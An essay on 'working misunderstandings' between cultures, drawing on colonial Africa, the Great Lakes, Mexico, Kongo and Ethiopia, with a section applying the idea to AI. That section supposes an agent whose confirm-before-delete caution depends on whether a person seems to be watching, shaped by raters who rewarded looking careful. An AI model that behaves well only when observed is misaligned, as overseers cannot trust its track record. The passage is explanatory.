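# Working misunderstandings between cultures and what they teach about reading AI behaviour

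## What a working misunderstanding is

A working misunderstanding is cooperation that continues while the parties interpret what they are doing together differently. Usually neither side knows of the difference, though sometimes one does. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan brought the term into ethnography in 1964 to describe colonial rule in Africa, and researchers have since applied it to aid projects, marriages, fair-trade coffee and laws that one country copies from another. The idea is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because people who rely on AI systems act on their interpretations of how those systems behave, and these can be mistaken for a long time before a problem appears.

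In an invented case, a trader comes up a river every dry season, gives the headman of a village a sack of salt, and cuts ten logs in the village's forest. The trader thinks he has bought the logs. The headman thinks the trader is a guest who gives salt to acknowledge that the village owns the forest, and that a guest who does this may take the wood he needs. Both men are content, and after twenty seasons each would say he knows the other well.

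In the twenty-first season the trader needs no timber. He camps by the river as usual but brings no salt, since he is buying nothing. The headman thinks the salt is due anyway, and that a guest who withholds it is denying that the forest belongs to the village. This is a diverging case, meaning a situation in which the two interpretations call for different actions. The twenty good seasons contained no such case. Both readings predicted salt and logs every time, so those seasons made both men confident without giving either man any evidence for his own reading over the other's.

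### Bohannan's colony and Sahlins's event

Bohannan wanted to explain how a colony could hold together. In *Africa and Africans*, he wrote that European rulers assessed the political and economic situation in terms of European culture, while Africans assessed it in terms of their own various cultures. The two assessments were complementary on some matters, which he attributed to a common humanity and some common heritage, and diverged on others because the two sides had separate histories. In a passage that *Working misunderstandings and notions of collaboration* (Mörike, 2016) quotes at length, he wrote that "neither really knew the 'codes'" of the other, meaning the connotations that words and deeds carried for the other side. The arrangement worked, he added, as long as the two systems stayed apart. Closer dealings would presumably create more situations that the two sides could interpret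 differently.

Dorward's *Ethnography and Administration* (1974) applies the term "working misunderstanding" to British rule over the Tiv of Nigeria and traces the misunderstandings to conceptual models that had made sense in quite different circumstances. On this account, people misread others because they interpret them in a way that has worked well elsewhere.

Marshall Sahlins, another American anthropologist, gave the idea its general form in 1982, in an essay on the death of Captain Cook in Hawaii. He described a "parallel encoding", in which two cultural orders each attach a special value to the same event and the two values happen to be congruent. He also called this "symbolic serendipity", which emphasises luck, though some cases depend on it less. Mörike reports that Guido Sprenger distinguishes misunderstandings of Sahlins's kind from structured ones, in which the parties share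 a term whose meanings partly overlap. The trader and the headman share no such term, and the same act happens to suit them both.

The idea drew criticism immediately. In September 1964 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books admired Bohannan's chapters on African social life, but listed his historical errors and called the working misunderstanding "quite unenlightening", without saying why. Kirk Hoppe objected more pointedly in 1996 that describing colonial rule as a kind of miscommunication can hide the power that held it up. Cole (2014) reports this objection in *Working Mis/Understandings* and accepts it as legitimate. A subject who pays a tax may understand it perfectly well and have no choice, so continued dealings between two sides do not show that a misunderstanding sustained them. Cole also objects to treating colonisers and colonised as two solid blocs, since each had interests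 that cut across the divide. She keeps the term but adds that the two sides rarely understand each other equally badly, because the weaker party has more reason to study the stronger one.

### What "working" means

A misunderstanding is "working" if it lets people keep cooperating, even if they don't achieve their stated goal. *Working Misunderstandings* (Watkins and Swidler, 2013) describes HIV prevention projects in Malawi, where foreign donors pay, educated Malawian brokers run the projects, and villagers are supposed to benefit. Nearly everyone there supports "fighting stigma". Western donors take the phrase to mean human rights and resistance to discrimination, while villagers take it to mean the ordinary duty to look after sick relatives and neighbours. Churches like it because it lets them act against AIDS without talking about condoms or about who in the congregation has lovers. Watkins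 and Swidler found no rigorous study showing that less stigma means less transmission, and they judge the non-medical approaches to prevention largely ineffective. But the projects satisfy each group well enough to keep it taking part.

In one case from the same study, the misunderstanding often fails to work. Donors and brokers agree that women are "vulnerable" and that something must be done. Donors picture poor women who need the power to refuse unsafe sex. Outside the meeting room, many of the Malawian brokers talk of women in miniskirts who tempt good men and infect them. The two groups can use the same slogan but can't easily agree on a policy, because the first view implies giving women more freedom and the second implies giving them less. The difference was obvious when local leaders proposed to lock up sex workers, and when police arrested and forcibly tested some in 2009.

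Mörike makes the stronger claim that people in such arrangements manage to deal with each other much more because of the misunderstanding than in spite of it. One of her examples comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who collected accounts of a successful campaign against a logging company in Indonesia. Village elders, provincial nature lovers and national activists seemed to be describing different events. A frank discussion might have split them. But nobody observed how the campaign would have gone if they had understood each other, so the "because" remains a reasonable guess. The churches in Malawi are better evidence for the claim, since we can name the subject that frank talk would have forced them to discuss.

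### Error, deceit, vagueness and open fictions

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, offers a definition precise enough to sort the neighbouring cases. Let *M* be the meaning a speaker sought to communicate and *M̂* the meaning the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding exists when

*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*

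where *d* measures how far apart the meanings are and *τ* is the point at which the difference matters. It matters when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Whether anybody notices is a separate question. Abbaschian distinguishes misunderstandings that stay undetected, those that people detect but fail to resolve, and those that they detect and resolve. By this standard the trader and the headman misunderstood each other from the first season. Their actions matched, but one believed he had made a purchase and the other believed he had received a guest.

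A plain error is usually a mistake about a thing. Someone who mistakes salt for sugar finds out at the first taste. The trader and the headman are each right about what a gift of salt means at home, but each is wrong about what it means to the other man, and their ordinary dealings give them little chance to find out.

Deceit is harder to distinguish from a working misunderstanding. Abbaschian excludes it from the definition because it is a deliberate attempt to induce a false belief, but Cole's fieldwork among Malagasy women married to Frenchmen includes a case close to the boundary. Vola had already brought three sisters to France when her family in Madagascar asked her to help another girl, her father's child out of wedlock. Her husband Pierre was tired of guests, but he gave way when Vola told him the girl was her sister. The Malagasy word for sister covers more relatives than the French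 word does, which Vola knew and Pierre did not. When Cole asked whether Vola had ever explained the relationship, a friend answered for her that "all truths are not worth telling."

What Vola said was true in one of the two languages of kinship, and Cole points out that many of these couples stay married far longer than the five years or so that citizenship requires, and have children, businesses and elderly parents to look after. That seems enough to call it a working misunderstanding, though only one party can foresee the case where the two understandings diverge. Mörike concedes that nobody has yet drawn the line between deliberately maintaining a misunderstanding and deceiving someone. Vola's case suggests this is because the same sentence can be honest in one language of kinship and misleading in the other.

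Deliberate vagueness means choosing a term because it leaves room for different readings. Aid organisations in Malawi direct help to "orphans and vulnerable children". Orphans attract donations, but only 3.0 percent of Malawian children had lost both parents, so the organisations also counted children who had lost one, which raised the figure to 13.2 percent. Aid for orphans still caused envy in villages where orphans often live with better-off relatives and other children are poorer. Adding "vulnerable children" let village committees help whomever they thought needed it. Watkins and Swidler call the phrase a "strategically calibrated, if unacknowledged, compromise". Abbaschian notes that ambiguity is a property of the message, so the phrase becomes a misunderstanding only when someone misreads it, for example when a donor takes it to mean "children without parents" and sends money on that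 belief.

Sometimes both sides know they are sharing a fiction. In the Mumbai firm where Mörike did her fieldwork, teams gave each other deadlines earlier than the real ones, and the recipients knew it. This also happens on a smaller scale in conversation. *Misunderstanding as a resource in interaction*, an analysis of recorded talk, describes misunderstandings that speakers display, or produce together, to handle a practical difficulty between them. From outside, a shared fiction can look just like a working misunderstanding. The diverging case tells them apart by whether anyone is surprised, and nobody in the office is surprised when work arrives after a false deadline.

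### Who is involved, and whether anyone keeps it going

Mörike classifies working misunderstandings by who misunderstands whom and by whether anyone keeps the misunderstanding going on purpose. The people under study may misunderstand each other, or the misunderstanding may be between them and the researcher.

Mörike gives examples of researchers who misunderstood without knowing it. Johannes Fabian heard from an informant about a *muzungu* who had joined a religious movement in Zimbabwe, and pictured a white man. Years later he realised that the informant had meant Benetta Jules-Rosette, an African-American woman and a fellow anthropologist. Christian Papinot showed people in northern Madagascar close-up photographs of painted decorations on buses, hoping to hear what the decorations meant. The viewers took the cropped pictures as a riddle and tried to name the driver, which led them to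 talk about the rivalries between drivers that the decorations expressed. As an example of a deliberate working misunderstanding, she cites a study of two shamans in Iquitos, Peru. One had travelled in Europe, knew what Western visitors expected of a shaman, and shaped his conduct to fit. The other could not do this and failed to attract them.

| | Nobody keeps it going on purpose | Someone keeps it going on purpose |
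|---|---|---|
| Among the people under study | "Fighting stigma" in Malawi; the logging campaign in Indonesia | Vola's "sister"; the travelled shaman in Peru |
| Between them and the researcher | Fabian's *muzungu*; Papinot's photographs | The later part of Mörike's own fieldwork in Mumbai |

The classifications in the left-hand column are less certain than they look. Mörike puts cases there when the published account gives no sign of intent. Yet Watkins and Swidler describe brokers, the go-betweens through whom the other parties deal with each other, who speak of women's vulnerability in policy meetings and of temptresses in the corridor. On that theme at least, these brokers seem to know both codes.

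The table omits one variant, in which the people under study adjust their behaviour to suit what the researcher already believes. Mörike thinks this can happen but found no instance in the literature. It would be hard to uncover, as Mörike notes, because the researcher would see only confirmation.

### Why one behaviour of an AI system fits several explanations

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful to people. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, which it uses to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)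 over the text. Further training uses examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. It again adjusts the numbers, this time to make answers that scored well more likely.

No one writes down the reasons for the behaviour that training produces. Training selects for outputs, and quite different internal processes can produce the same outputs on the cases it covered.

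An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, to carry out a task. Suppose an agent has asked for confirmation before every deletion for six months. Its owner concludes that it avoids steps nobody can undo, and training may have produced something like that. Training may also have produced a narrower habit of asking whenever the word "delete" occurs in the task. Or the agent's asking may depend on signs that a person is reading along, because raters gave higher scores to answers that asked first. The six months of records fit all three explanations, but the explanations predict different behaviour when the agent has to overwrite a database, which is just as final but may not involve the word "delete", or when it works through the night with nobody there.

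The owner holds an unverified interpretation, which is a belief about why a partner behaves as it does. The belief fits past behaviour, but nobody has tested it in a diverging case or by inspection. Inspection would have meant asking the headman, while for a model it means examining the computation inside. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, token by token, so reading it does not amount to inspection. Researchers have to find out by experiment how faithful the text is, meaning how far it reflects what determined the answer.

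Ratings add a complication close to Mörike's missing variant. If raters prefer behaviour that looks careful to them, training pushes the system towards what looks careful, and the people who then observe it see what they expected. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Both sides in Bohannan's account had interpretations of the colony. People disagree about whether a language model has an interpretation of what it and its user are doing together. The weaker notion of an interpretive gap avoids this dispute. An interpretive gap is the difference between what people take an AI system's behaviour to mean and what produces that behaviour, or between what people mean and what the system acts on.

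Abbaschian constructs a scenario in which AI systems misread people and a person misreads an AI system. A head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry and does not say whether the ministry should make preparations or act, because the difference seems obvious. The assistant writes the letter using the more consequential reading. The ministry's own assistant then mistakes the letter's query for an order and summarises it for the minister. The minister takes the summary's lack of hedging for urgency, when it is only a by-product of summarising. Because the summary is clear, the minister has little cause to ask what the head of state meant. The first assistant removed the doubt that might have prompted the question when it chose a reading.

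## Arrangements that lasted for generations

The trader and the headman had twenty good seasons. Real arrangements of this kind in North America, Mexico and Africa lasted fifty years, a century or longer, until the grandchildren of the people who began them took them for granted. Some lasted because each side needed the other, and others partly because of force. Even when they lasted, they did not always benefit both sides.

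### The French and the peoples of the Great Lakes

In the late seventeenth century the French had a few posts and missions around the Great Lakes, in what they called the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country, but no means of governing the people there, most of whom spoke Algonquian languages. Both the French and the Algonquians wanted help against the Iroquois. The French also wanted furs and allies against the English, while the Algonquians wanted goods and someone to settle quarrels among themselves. White (1991), in *The Middle Ground*, describes how each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it took to be the other's values. These appeals were often mistaken, but they gave rise to customs that belonged to neither side, which White calls the middle ground. He writes that "any congruence, no matter how tenuous, can be put to work" as long as both sides accept it.

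The word "father" was one such congruence. The Algonquians called the French governor at Quebec Onontio, and in the language of the alliance he was their father and they were his children. To the French this meant that he commanded and they obeyed, as people obeyed God and the king. The Ottawas, one of the allied peoples, thought of a father as someone kind and generous who protected his children. Children owed a father respect, but he could not force them to do anything. Onontio was a good father in both senses when he gave presents and settled quarrels, but the two meanings conflicted when he gave orders.

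Many people carried messages between the two sides, including Jesuit missionaries, post commanders, traders and the chiefs through whom the French dealt with the villages. Algonquian women who married or lived with French traders probably did more of this work day to day than any of them, though the documents rarely mention these women. Some of their children also became mediators.

Killings strained the arrangement most. White's *O middle ground* (2020), a Portuguese translation of the book's central chapter, reports that France's own allies killed thirty-nine French traders in 1684 alone. Under French law, the state found the individual killer and put him to death. Algonquians cared more about which group the killer came from. If that group was an ally, it could "cover" the dead by giving goods to the relatives, or "raise" them by giving a captive to take the dead person's place. Only a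 killing by enemies, or by allies who refused to make amends, called for a killing in return.

In 1682 or 1683, several sons of a Chippewa chief named Achiganaga and a Menominee man robbed and killed two Frenchmen on Lake Superior. Daniel Greysolon Dulhut, who led the French in the area, arrested Achiganaga, all his sons and the Menominee man. The local Chippewas offered him the calumet, a ceremonial pipe that stood for peace, and then captives to raise the dead. His envoy refused both. Dulhut called a council of Ottawa, Chippewa and Huron-Petun elders and treated it as a jury, with relatives of the accused as their lawyers. The elders went along with this, apparently because they expected the French to accept compensation once the ritual was over. All the accused except Achiganaga confessed. Dulhut then told the elders to carry out the executions themselves. The elders, for whom this would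 have amounted to declaring war on the condemned men's peoples, were too shocked to answer.

Dulhut decided to carry out the executions himself. Frenchmen wintering nearby begged him not to, because the condemned men's relatives would take revenge on them. He took advice from the Frenchman who knew the lake peoples best and reduced the number of executions from three to two, one for each dead Frenchman. He reasoned that the Indians could not object because they also killed man for man, but they applied that practice to enemies. The Ottawas asked him for mercy and reminded him that they had once spared an Iroquois prisoner because Onontio wanted it. Dulhut replied that the Iroquois was a prisoner of war and these men were murderers. The Ottawas took this to mean that the French wanted to spare enemies and kill friends.

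A chief called Oumamens found a way out by speaking for the Chippewas and praising Dulhut's mercy, because Dulhut had released Achiganaga and all but one of his sons. But Dulhut's own speech was about deterrence. An hour later he executed the two men in front of four hundred warriors. Over the following days, the Ottawas and Huron-Petuns, on whose land this had happened, treated the executions as two more killings to settle. They gave wampum (belts of shell beads) to the French for their dead and to the families of the two men. Dulhut also gave Achiganaga many presents for the loss of his son.

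Dulhut's is the only detailed account, and he needed to justify his conduct. But he seems unlikely to have invented the presents to Achiganaga, since they make no sense as French justice. The killing was a diverging case, and unlike the trader and the headman, both sides saw the difference while they argued. Neither adopted the other's view of murder, but they found a series of acts that the French could call punishment and the Algonquians could call compensation, and the alliance survived.

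This became a custom through later killings. In 1706, during fighting between allied peoples at Detroit, the French shot a young Ottawa leader, and Ottawa warriors killed a French priest and a soldier. Governor Vaudreuil demanded the head of Le Pesant, the Ottawa chief he held responsible, although he knew that no Ottawa leader had the authority to hand over another. The Ottawa speaker, Otontagan, said he had nothing to fear because he had a good father, and offered two captives to bring the priest back to life. Cadillac, the commander at Detroit, broke the deadlock by asking for Le Pesant's surrender without settling whether he would be executed. The Ottawas could then treat the chief as a captive given to raise the dead.

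Le Pesant arrived on 24 September 1707, trembled, and said he was a dead man. He escaped from the fort that night. He was nearly seventy and notoriously fat, and Governor Vaudreuil did not believe that he had slipped past the sentries. Vaudreuil reported that Le Pesant and Cadillac's envoy had agreed on everything beforehand. By this point the French and Ottawas were at least partly sharing a fiction that satisfied them both. But Cadillac had promised the Miamis Le Pesant's death, and they were not satisfied. They soon killed some Ottawas and some Frenchmen.

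By 1723 the custom applied even when both killer and victim were French. A French storekeeper named Perillaut killed a French soldier with his sword, and a French court condemned him to death. Kaskaskia chiefs, who traded with him, came with thirty warriors to ask the French to spare him. One of the chiefs, a Christian, argued that God forgives those who ask and that the French should too. The commander thought it dangerous to refuse and agreed to seek a royal pardon, and Perillaut was free within weeks. In 1754 another governor told an officer to get hold of some killers and then pardon them in the customary way. The custom was by then about seventy years old, but some of the French still wanted to execute killers, and some Algonquians still hesitated to give up their relatives.

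### What the middle ground needed, and how it failed

For such a place to form, White says, an empire or state must meet people who live without one. Power between them must be roughly balanced, each side must need or want something the other has, and neither must be able to muster enough force to compel the other. The two sides then rely on mediation. In *Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings* (2006), White separates the process from the place. He thinks people misread each other usefully almost everywhere, but seldom build a lasting common world on those misreadings, because that takes what he calls infrastructure: missions, posts, a network of chiefs, and rituals repeated often enough for people to know them.

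His example is Bourgmont, a French officer who deserted his post at Detroit in 1706, went west and married into the Missouri people. The French later took him back because he knew the country. From 1723 he tried to extend the alliance onto the Great Plains with the same pipes, councils and talk of fathers and children. He made peace between peoples who had fought for years, and drew the plains Apache away from the Spanish. Then he went home to France. With nobody left to bring gifts or settle quarrels, the peace fell apart, and the Apache suffered most. Bourgmont was as skilled a go-between as the French had, which suggests that the Great Lakes alliance lasted less because of gifted individuals than because many people kept repeating its customs.

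The British inherited the alliance when they conquered Canada in 1760, and their commander-in-chief, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the presents. *'To Keep Them in Proper Subjection'* (Farrell, 1985) sets out his reasons, which made some sense. Amherst thought that presents were expensive, that the Indians could buy what they needed once trade was running, and that free powder would only make them hunt less. He also pointed to the French, who had spent enormous sums on presents and whose allies had still deserted them as soon as the British army came near. He wrote that people who behaved badly "must be punished, but not bribed."

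Amherst took the desertions as proof that presents bought nothing. They would fit the other reading just as well, since a father who can no longer protect his children is failing in his role. McDonnell (2016), in *The Native Americans Who Drew the French and British Into War*, proposes calling the presents rent. The Odawa (another name for the Ottawas) controlled the strait of Michilimackinac, between Lakes Huron and Michigan. They were happy to have a British post there if the garrison grew no corn of its own, let French traders carry on, and handed over goods twice a year. A commander who stopped the presents as if they were a bribe may have saved money, but he would have been withholding rent and should have expected trouble with the Odawa.

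William Johnson, the superintendent for Indian affairs, warned Amherst that the Indians were used to abundant presents and that it might be unwise to stop the presents all at once. Captain Campbell at Detroit was so worried that he hid Amherst's limits on powder, arms and liquor from his own interpreters, which kept part of the old arrangement going for a while. In May 1763 the peoples of the region attacked. They destroyed nine British forts, killed or captured hundreds of people, and besieged Detroit. That month Amherst was still puzzled that they could be so hostile after experiencing British "bounty".

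Presents were only one cause of the war. The British also built forts on Indian land over the owners' objections, and with the French beaten, the Indians could see no purpose for the forts except a war against themselves. Amherst had prepared for an attack, so Farrell does not think he was careless, but he wrongly assumed that his preparations would deter one. In White's terms, Amherst believed too early that he could compel the other side. McDonnell reports that in 1764 the British gave out about £58,000 in presents and provisions to end the war. The Crown recalled Amherst, and according to American Heritage, his successor and Johnson secretly agreed to exempt the Great Lakes peoples from British law.

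The middle ground came back for a time. White dates its end to the early American republic, when Indians no longer had the power to force white people to deal with them on shared terms. People had found and repaired misreadings for over a century, and they stopped when one side no longer needed the other, so the misreadings themselves did not end the middle ground.

### White's critics

Historians have attacked White's account of the balance of power from both sides. Gilles Havard argues that the French were the masters of the upper country and used mediation to manage Indians. White replies in a 2011 preface that mediation was largely a native practice, that it was slow and expensive, and that French officials often hated it. He says the French were strongest when they gave goods away and covered the dead, and weakest when they used force.

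Others think White made the French too important. Isaac, in *Historia Nostra*, a short survey of the debate, points to the claim that Iroquois attacks had shattered the Algonquian peoples, who could rebuild only with French support. He counts Bohaker (2006), whose *Nindoodemag* examines kinship networks in the eastern Great Lakes in the same century, among the scholars who have disproved this claim. Sturtevant (2011) likewise treats the peoples who settled around Detroit as distinct communities with their own politics. Kathleen DuVal remarks that only fairly weak people want the compromises of a middle ground, and McDonnell calls White "simply wrong".

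This second criticism seems the stronger one, at least on where the alliance came from. People with working kinship networks across the lakes did not need a French father to reunite them. But it does less damage to the account of the killings, because Dulhut had only a few dozen men, with four hundred warriors watching him, and had to compromise whether his hosts were refugees or a confident regional power. Still, a good deal of what White presents as a joint invention may have been native diplomacy that the French learned to follow.

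James Merrell objects that misunderstanding led nowhere on the Pennsylvania frontier. He found that "misunderstanding and mistrust ruled" there, and that even the mediators could not see past their differences. White answers that Merrell is looking for mutual understanding, while White claims only that people built something on their misunderstandings. He adds that historians know these Indians mostly through colonial records, so a historian who says the colonists understood nothing has little basis for claiming to know better. That is a good argument that some communication took place, but it doesn't show how much, and Pennsylvania remains a case where people misread each other for decades and achieved little by it.

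Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, is more sympathetic, and admits he has used "middle ground" loosely for any sort of compromise. He worries that the concept may not apply well elsewhere, because it depends on roughly equal power, which is rare. Central Mexico is a useful test, because power there was very unequal and the misreadings lasted anyway.

### Town government in central Mexico

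Spaniards and their native allies captured the Aztec capital in 1521, and Spain ruled central Mexico for the next three hundred years. The Nahuas, who spoke Nahuatl, soon learned to write their language in Roman letters and left thousands of wills, land sales and council records. The historian James Lockhart based *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) on these documents. He found that Spaniards and Nahuas often used the same institution for generations while each assumed it worked like a similar one in their own culture, and neither took much interest in what the other thought. He called this double mistaken identity.

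Town government is his best example. Nahuas lived in local states, each called an *altepetl*, with a territory and a ruling dynasty. An altepetl had several parts, each with its own head, which took turns supplying labour and tribute in a fixed order. None was the capital of the others. Spaniards took the altepetl for a Castilian town, with a head settlement that governed the villages around it, and gave it a Spanish-style town council with a governor, judges and councillors. The Nahuas filled these posts in ways that suited an altepetl. The dynastic ruler often became the first governor, and each part expected its share of the offices. In Tlaxcala, which had four main parts, the governorship rotated among them.

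Spanish officials saw a town council with the right titles that delivered tribute and workers, while the Nahua nobles saw their own state, still governing itself under some new titles. Both sides got a lot of what they wanted. A small number of Spaniards could draw on the labour of a large population without running its affairs, and local leaders kept their positions and much of their say over land and taxes. Friars, interpreters and Nahua notaries handled business between the two sides, and the notaries' papers went into Spanish files in much the expected form.

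Wills show the same thing on a smaller scale. In Spanish practice, a few witnesses attested that a will was genuine. Nahua wills often name more witnesses, including women, and Lockhart takes their presence to mean that the people affected agreed to the will's terms. A Spanish judge could accept the document without knowing that it recorded a kind of public consent.

The two views of the town did conflict when one part of an altepetl wanted to leave. The Spanish saw this as a subject village asking for promotion, while its own people could hold that they had never been subject to anyone. Many such places won separate status in the later colonial period. Their people argued in Spanish terms, for instance by pointing to their own church and officers, so the court could grant their requests without correcting its idea of what an altepetl was.

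Lockhart traces how these arrangements changed through three stages in the Nahuatl language. For about a generation after 1519, Nahuatl hardly changed, and people described new things with old words, calling a horse a kind of deer. From around 1540 or 1550 to the middle of the next century, when the town councils were also at their height, Nahuas borrowed many Spanish nouns but left their grammar mostly alone. After about 1640 or 1650 they borrowed verbs, small connecting words and Spanish sounds, which usually happens only where many people speak both languages. Lockhart attributes these changes to daily contact. As more Nahuas worked, traded and lived alongside Spaniards, they had less need for institutions to mediate between the two peoples.

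The double mistaken identity faded without a crisis as more people came to know both sides of it. This is a third possible ending, besides a war like that of 1763 and a patch like Dulhut's. The evidence for it is indirect, since a borrowed verb shows that bilingual people existed, but we have to infer that they also saw through the old confusion about towns. Meanwhile, epidemics killed most of the Nahua population in the first century of Spanish rule, and the councils had to meet Spanish demands with ever fewer people.

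Mexico complicates White's list of conditions. The Spaniards could compel the Nahuas, and did, but they could not have replaced thousands of local officials, and as long as the tribute arrived, they had no reason to ask what a council meant to its members. Mutual need seems to have mattered more than equal power. The Nahuas were also far better placed to learn how the Spaniards thought than the other way round, since they had to plead in Spanish courts.

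### Baptism in the kingdom of Kongo

It is less certain that there was any misunderstanding in Kongo, a large kingdom south of the lower Congo River, mostly in what is now northern Angola. Portuguese ships reached it in the early 1480s, and its king accepted baptism in 1491. His son Afonso I, who ruled until the early 1540s, made Catholicism the state religion, founded schools and sent young nobles to study in Portugal. Kings of Kongo went on calling themselves Catholic for more than three centuries.

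The kings of Kongo gained literate officials, a connection with Lisbon and Rome, and a royal cult that their rivals did not control. The Portuguese gained trade, above all in enslaved people, and the Church gained a Christian kingdom in Africa. There were never many foreign priests. They depended on Kongo interpreters and lay teachers, who did most of the religious instruction and kept it going during the long periods when the country had hardly any priests.

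The anthropologist Wyatt MacGaffey argued in *Dialogues of the Deaf* (1994) that each side mistook the other's ideas for its own. Kongo people held that the dead were white and lived across the water, so pale strangers arriving by sea fitted what they already believed. On his reading, baptism looked like initiation into a new and powerful cult. The priest put salt on the person's tongue, and Kongo people called the rite "to eat salt" and valued it as protection against witches. The missionaries called themselves *nganga*, the word for an expert who dealt with unseen powers, and translated "holy" with a term related to *nkisi*, an object that held such powers. The missionaries thought they were replacing the local religion, while their Kongo listeners could think they were practising a better version of it.

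In *The Development of an African Catholic Church in the Kingdom of Kongo* (1984), the historian John Thornton argues instead that Kongo Christianity was real, that Kongo people shaped and ran it themselves, and that the Church then recognised it. Rome made Afonso's son Henrique a bishop in 1518 and gave the Kongo capital its own diocese in 1596. Priests often complained about Kongo marriages, but they did not treat the country as heathen. In Thornton's view, the idea that the conversion was hollow owes much to nineteenth-century missionaries, who had stricter notions of what a Christian could believe. Catholics in Europe had also fitted their religion onto older beliefs about spirits and healing, and people don't usually conclude from this that they misunderstood baptism.

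Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a misunderstanding. MacGaffey asks how baptism fitted with a person's other beliefs, and on that question the two readings differed greatly. Thornton asks whether the people entitled to judge accepted these Christians as Christians, and for a long time they did. Abbaschian's standard suggests looking for cases where the two readings called for different actions.

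Missionaries in Kongo burned objects that their parishioners relied on for protection, and many people were eager for baptism but much less interested in church marriage. The best-known conflict involved Beatriz Kimpa Vita, a young noblewoman who announced around 1704 that Saint Anthony had entered her body, and who taught that Jesus had been born in Kongo. She had earlier trained as an nganga, and spirit possession was familiar in Kongo, but Capuchin friars considered it heresy. In 1706 the Kongo king Pedro IV had her burned.

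Beatriz's case supports both sides of the debate. Thousands of people had accepted her message as a valid form of Christianity, which is roughly what MacGaffey would predict. But the ruler who condemned her was also from Kongo, and he and the friars could agree on what heresy was, at least when it also threatened his throne. Perhaps the nobles at court shared much of the missionaries' understanding and many villagers shared less. If so, it would be a mistake to ask whether "the Kongo" misunderstood baptism, as though they all thought the same.

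The shared religion outlived the alliance with Portugal. Afonso complained to the Portuguese king as early as 1526 that traders were carrying off free people, including nobles. In 1665 an army from the Portuguese colony of Angola killed King António I in battle, and decades of civil war followed. Everyone involved understood these events well enough. The religion had never protected people from the slave trade, and the wars sent many more people into it.

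### The Tiv and the British

The Tiv are a farming people of the Benue valley in what is now central Nigeria. Before colonial rule they had no chiefs of the kind British officials looked for. Each person belonged to a small descent group that formed part of a larger one, and so on up to the Tiv as a whole. Groups that quarrelled would unite against a more distantly related group. Elders met to settle disputes, and an elder's influence depended on whether people chose to listen.

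The British took over the area in the first years of the twentieth century. Their policy in northern Nigeria was indirect rule, or government through existing native rulers. It had worked tolerably well in the Muslim emirates, which already had rulers, courts and tax collectors. Dorward, whose study of the Tiv borrowed Bohannan's term, describes officials who looked for the same institutions among the Tiv, who lacked them, and appointed chiefs when they found none. In the Tiv's view, they had invited the British in to settle disputes. An outsider can be useful as an arbitrator because he has no relatives in the quarrel.

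In everyday matters the two views were compatible. An officer who heard a case believed he was governing, and the people in front of him could believe he was doing what they had asked. The British got taxes and a fairly quiet district at low cost. Some Tiv got a hearing from someone outside their quarrels, and the men who became chiefs and court members got salaries and a new kind of power. These men, along with the interpreters and clerks, were also the go-betweens, so officials heard about the Tiv largely from the people who had gained most.

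The British and Tiv views differed on the chiefs. An arbitrator is not supposed to give one man lasting power over his equals, and the Tiv had particular reasons to fear such a man. They believed that influence came from *tsav*, a substance that grew on the heart. They thought it grew naturally in talented people, but that others increased it by eating human flesh. Bohannan's *Extra-Processual Events in Tiv Political Institutions* (1958) describes how movements against witchcraft periodically arose among the Tiv and removed power from people who had gained too much of it. Large ones broke out in 1929 and 1939, and their targets included chiefs who owed their position to the British.

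An official who took the chiefs to be traditional could easily see such a movement as an outbreak of superstition against lawful authority. For many Tiv it was closer to the normal remedy for a man who had become too powerful. The British tried to learn by commissioning studies of Tiv society, and in the 1930s they reorganised the administration around descent groups and councils of elders. This was closer to what the Tiv recognised, but the British still assumed that the right native authority already existed for them to find and work through. In the 1940s they created a new office, a single paramount chief for all the Tiv.

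The arrangement lasted about half a century, but that is weak evidence that it was good for the Tiv. The British had police and soldiers, so people who thought the arbitrator had overstepped could not simply send him home. Some Tiv did use British courts to their own advantage, and a conquered people may prefer a useful misunderstanding to more fighting. In the Great Lakes, an officer who misread his allies badly enough lost forts, whereas in Tivland most of the harm from a misreading fell on the people who lived under the chiefs. An official in a provincial capital could go on collecting taxes without learning that he had misread them.

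Riots against the local authorities and their supporters broke out across Tivland in 1960, the year of Nigerian independence, and again in 1964. Party politics played a large part in them by then. The chieftaincies the British had created were still in place, though the British were leaving or had left.

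## Agreements that meant different things in two languages

Much of what historians know about how the Ottawas or the Tiv understood their agreements comes from officials who misread them. Agreements written in two languages leave better evidence, because anyone who reads both languages can compare the versions. In Ethiopia, New Zealand and Japan, the documents show that the parties had accepted different terms. Some of the negotiators in these cases seem to have known about the difference and kept quiet, whereas the mediators of the Great Lakes looked for acts that both sides could accept.

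### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

Menelik II proclaimed himself emperor of Ethiopia in the spring of 1889. On 2 May, in his camp at Wuchale, he signed a treaty of friendship and commerce with Italy, which held the Red Sea port of Massawa. Count Pietro Antonelli, an explorer, diplomat and arms trader who had already negotiated one treaty with Menelik, signed for Italy. Most of the twenty articles dealt with practical matters such as the border, customs duties and runaway criminals.

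Article 17 of the *Treaty of Wuchale* dealt with foreign relations. In the Italian text, the emperor, Menelik, *consente di servirsi* (consents to make use) of the Italian government for all his business with other powers. The Amharic text instead has a verb meaning "can". Rubenson (1964), in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty*, translates it almost literally as "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with Italian help. Ethiopia had no permanent diplomats in Europe, so the Amharic text gave Menelik a service he could use or ignore, whereas the Italian text required him to conduct his foreign affairs through Rome.

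The Italian version of Article 19 declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority. The Amharic version makes the treaty "a faithful witness" once there are identical copies in both languages, but no such copies ever existed.

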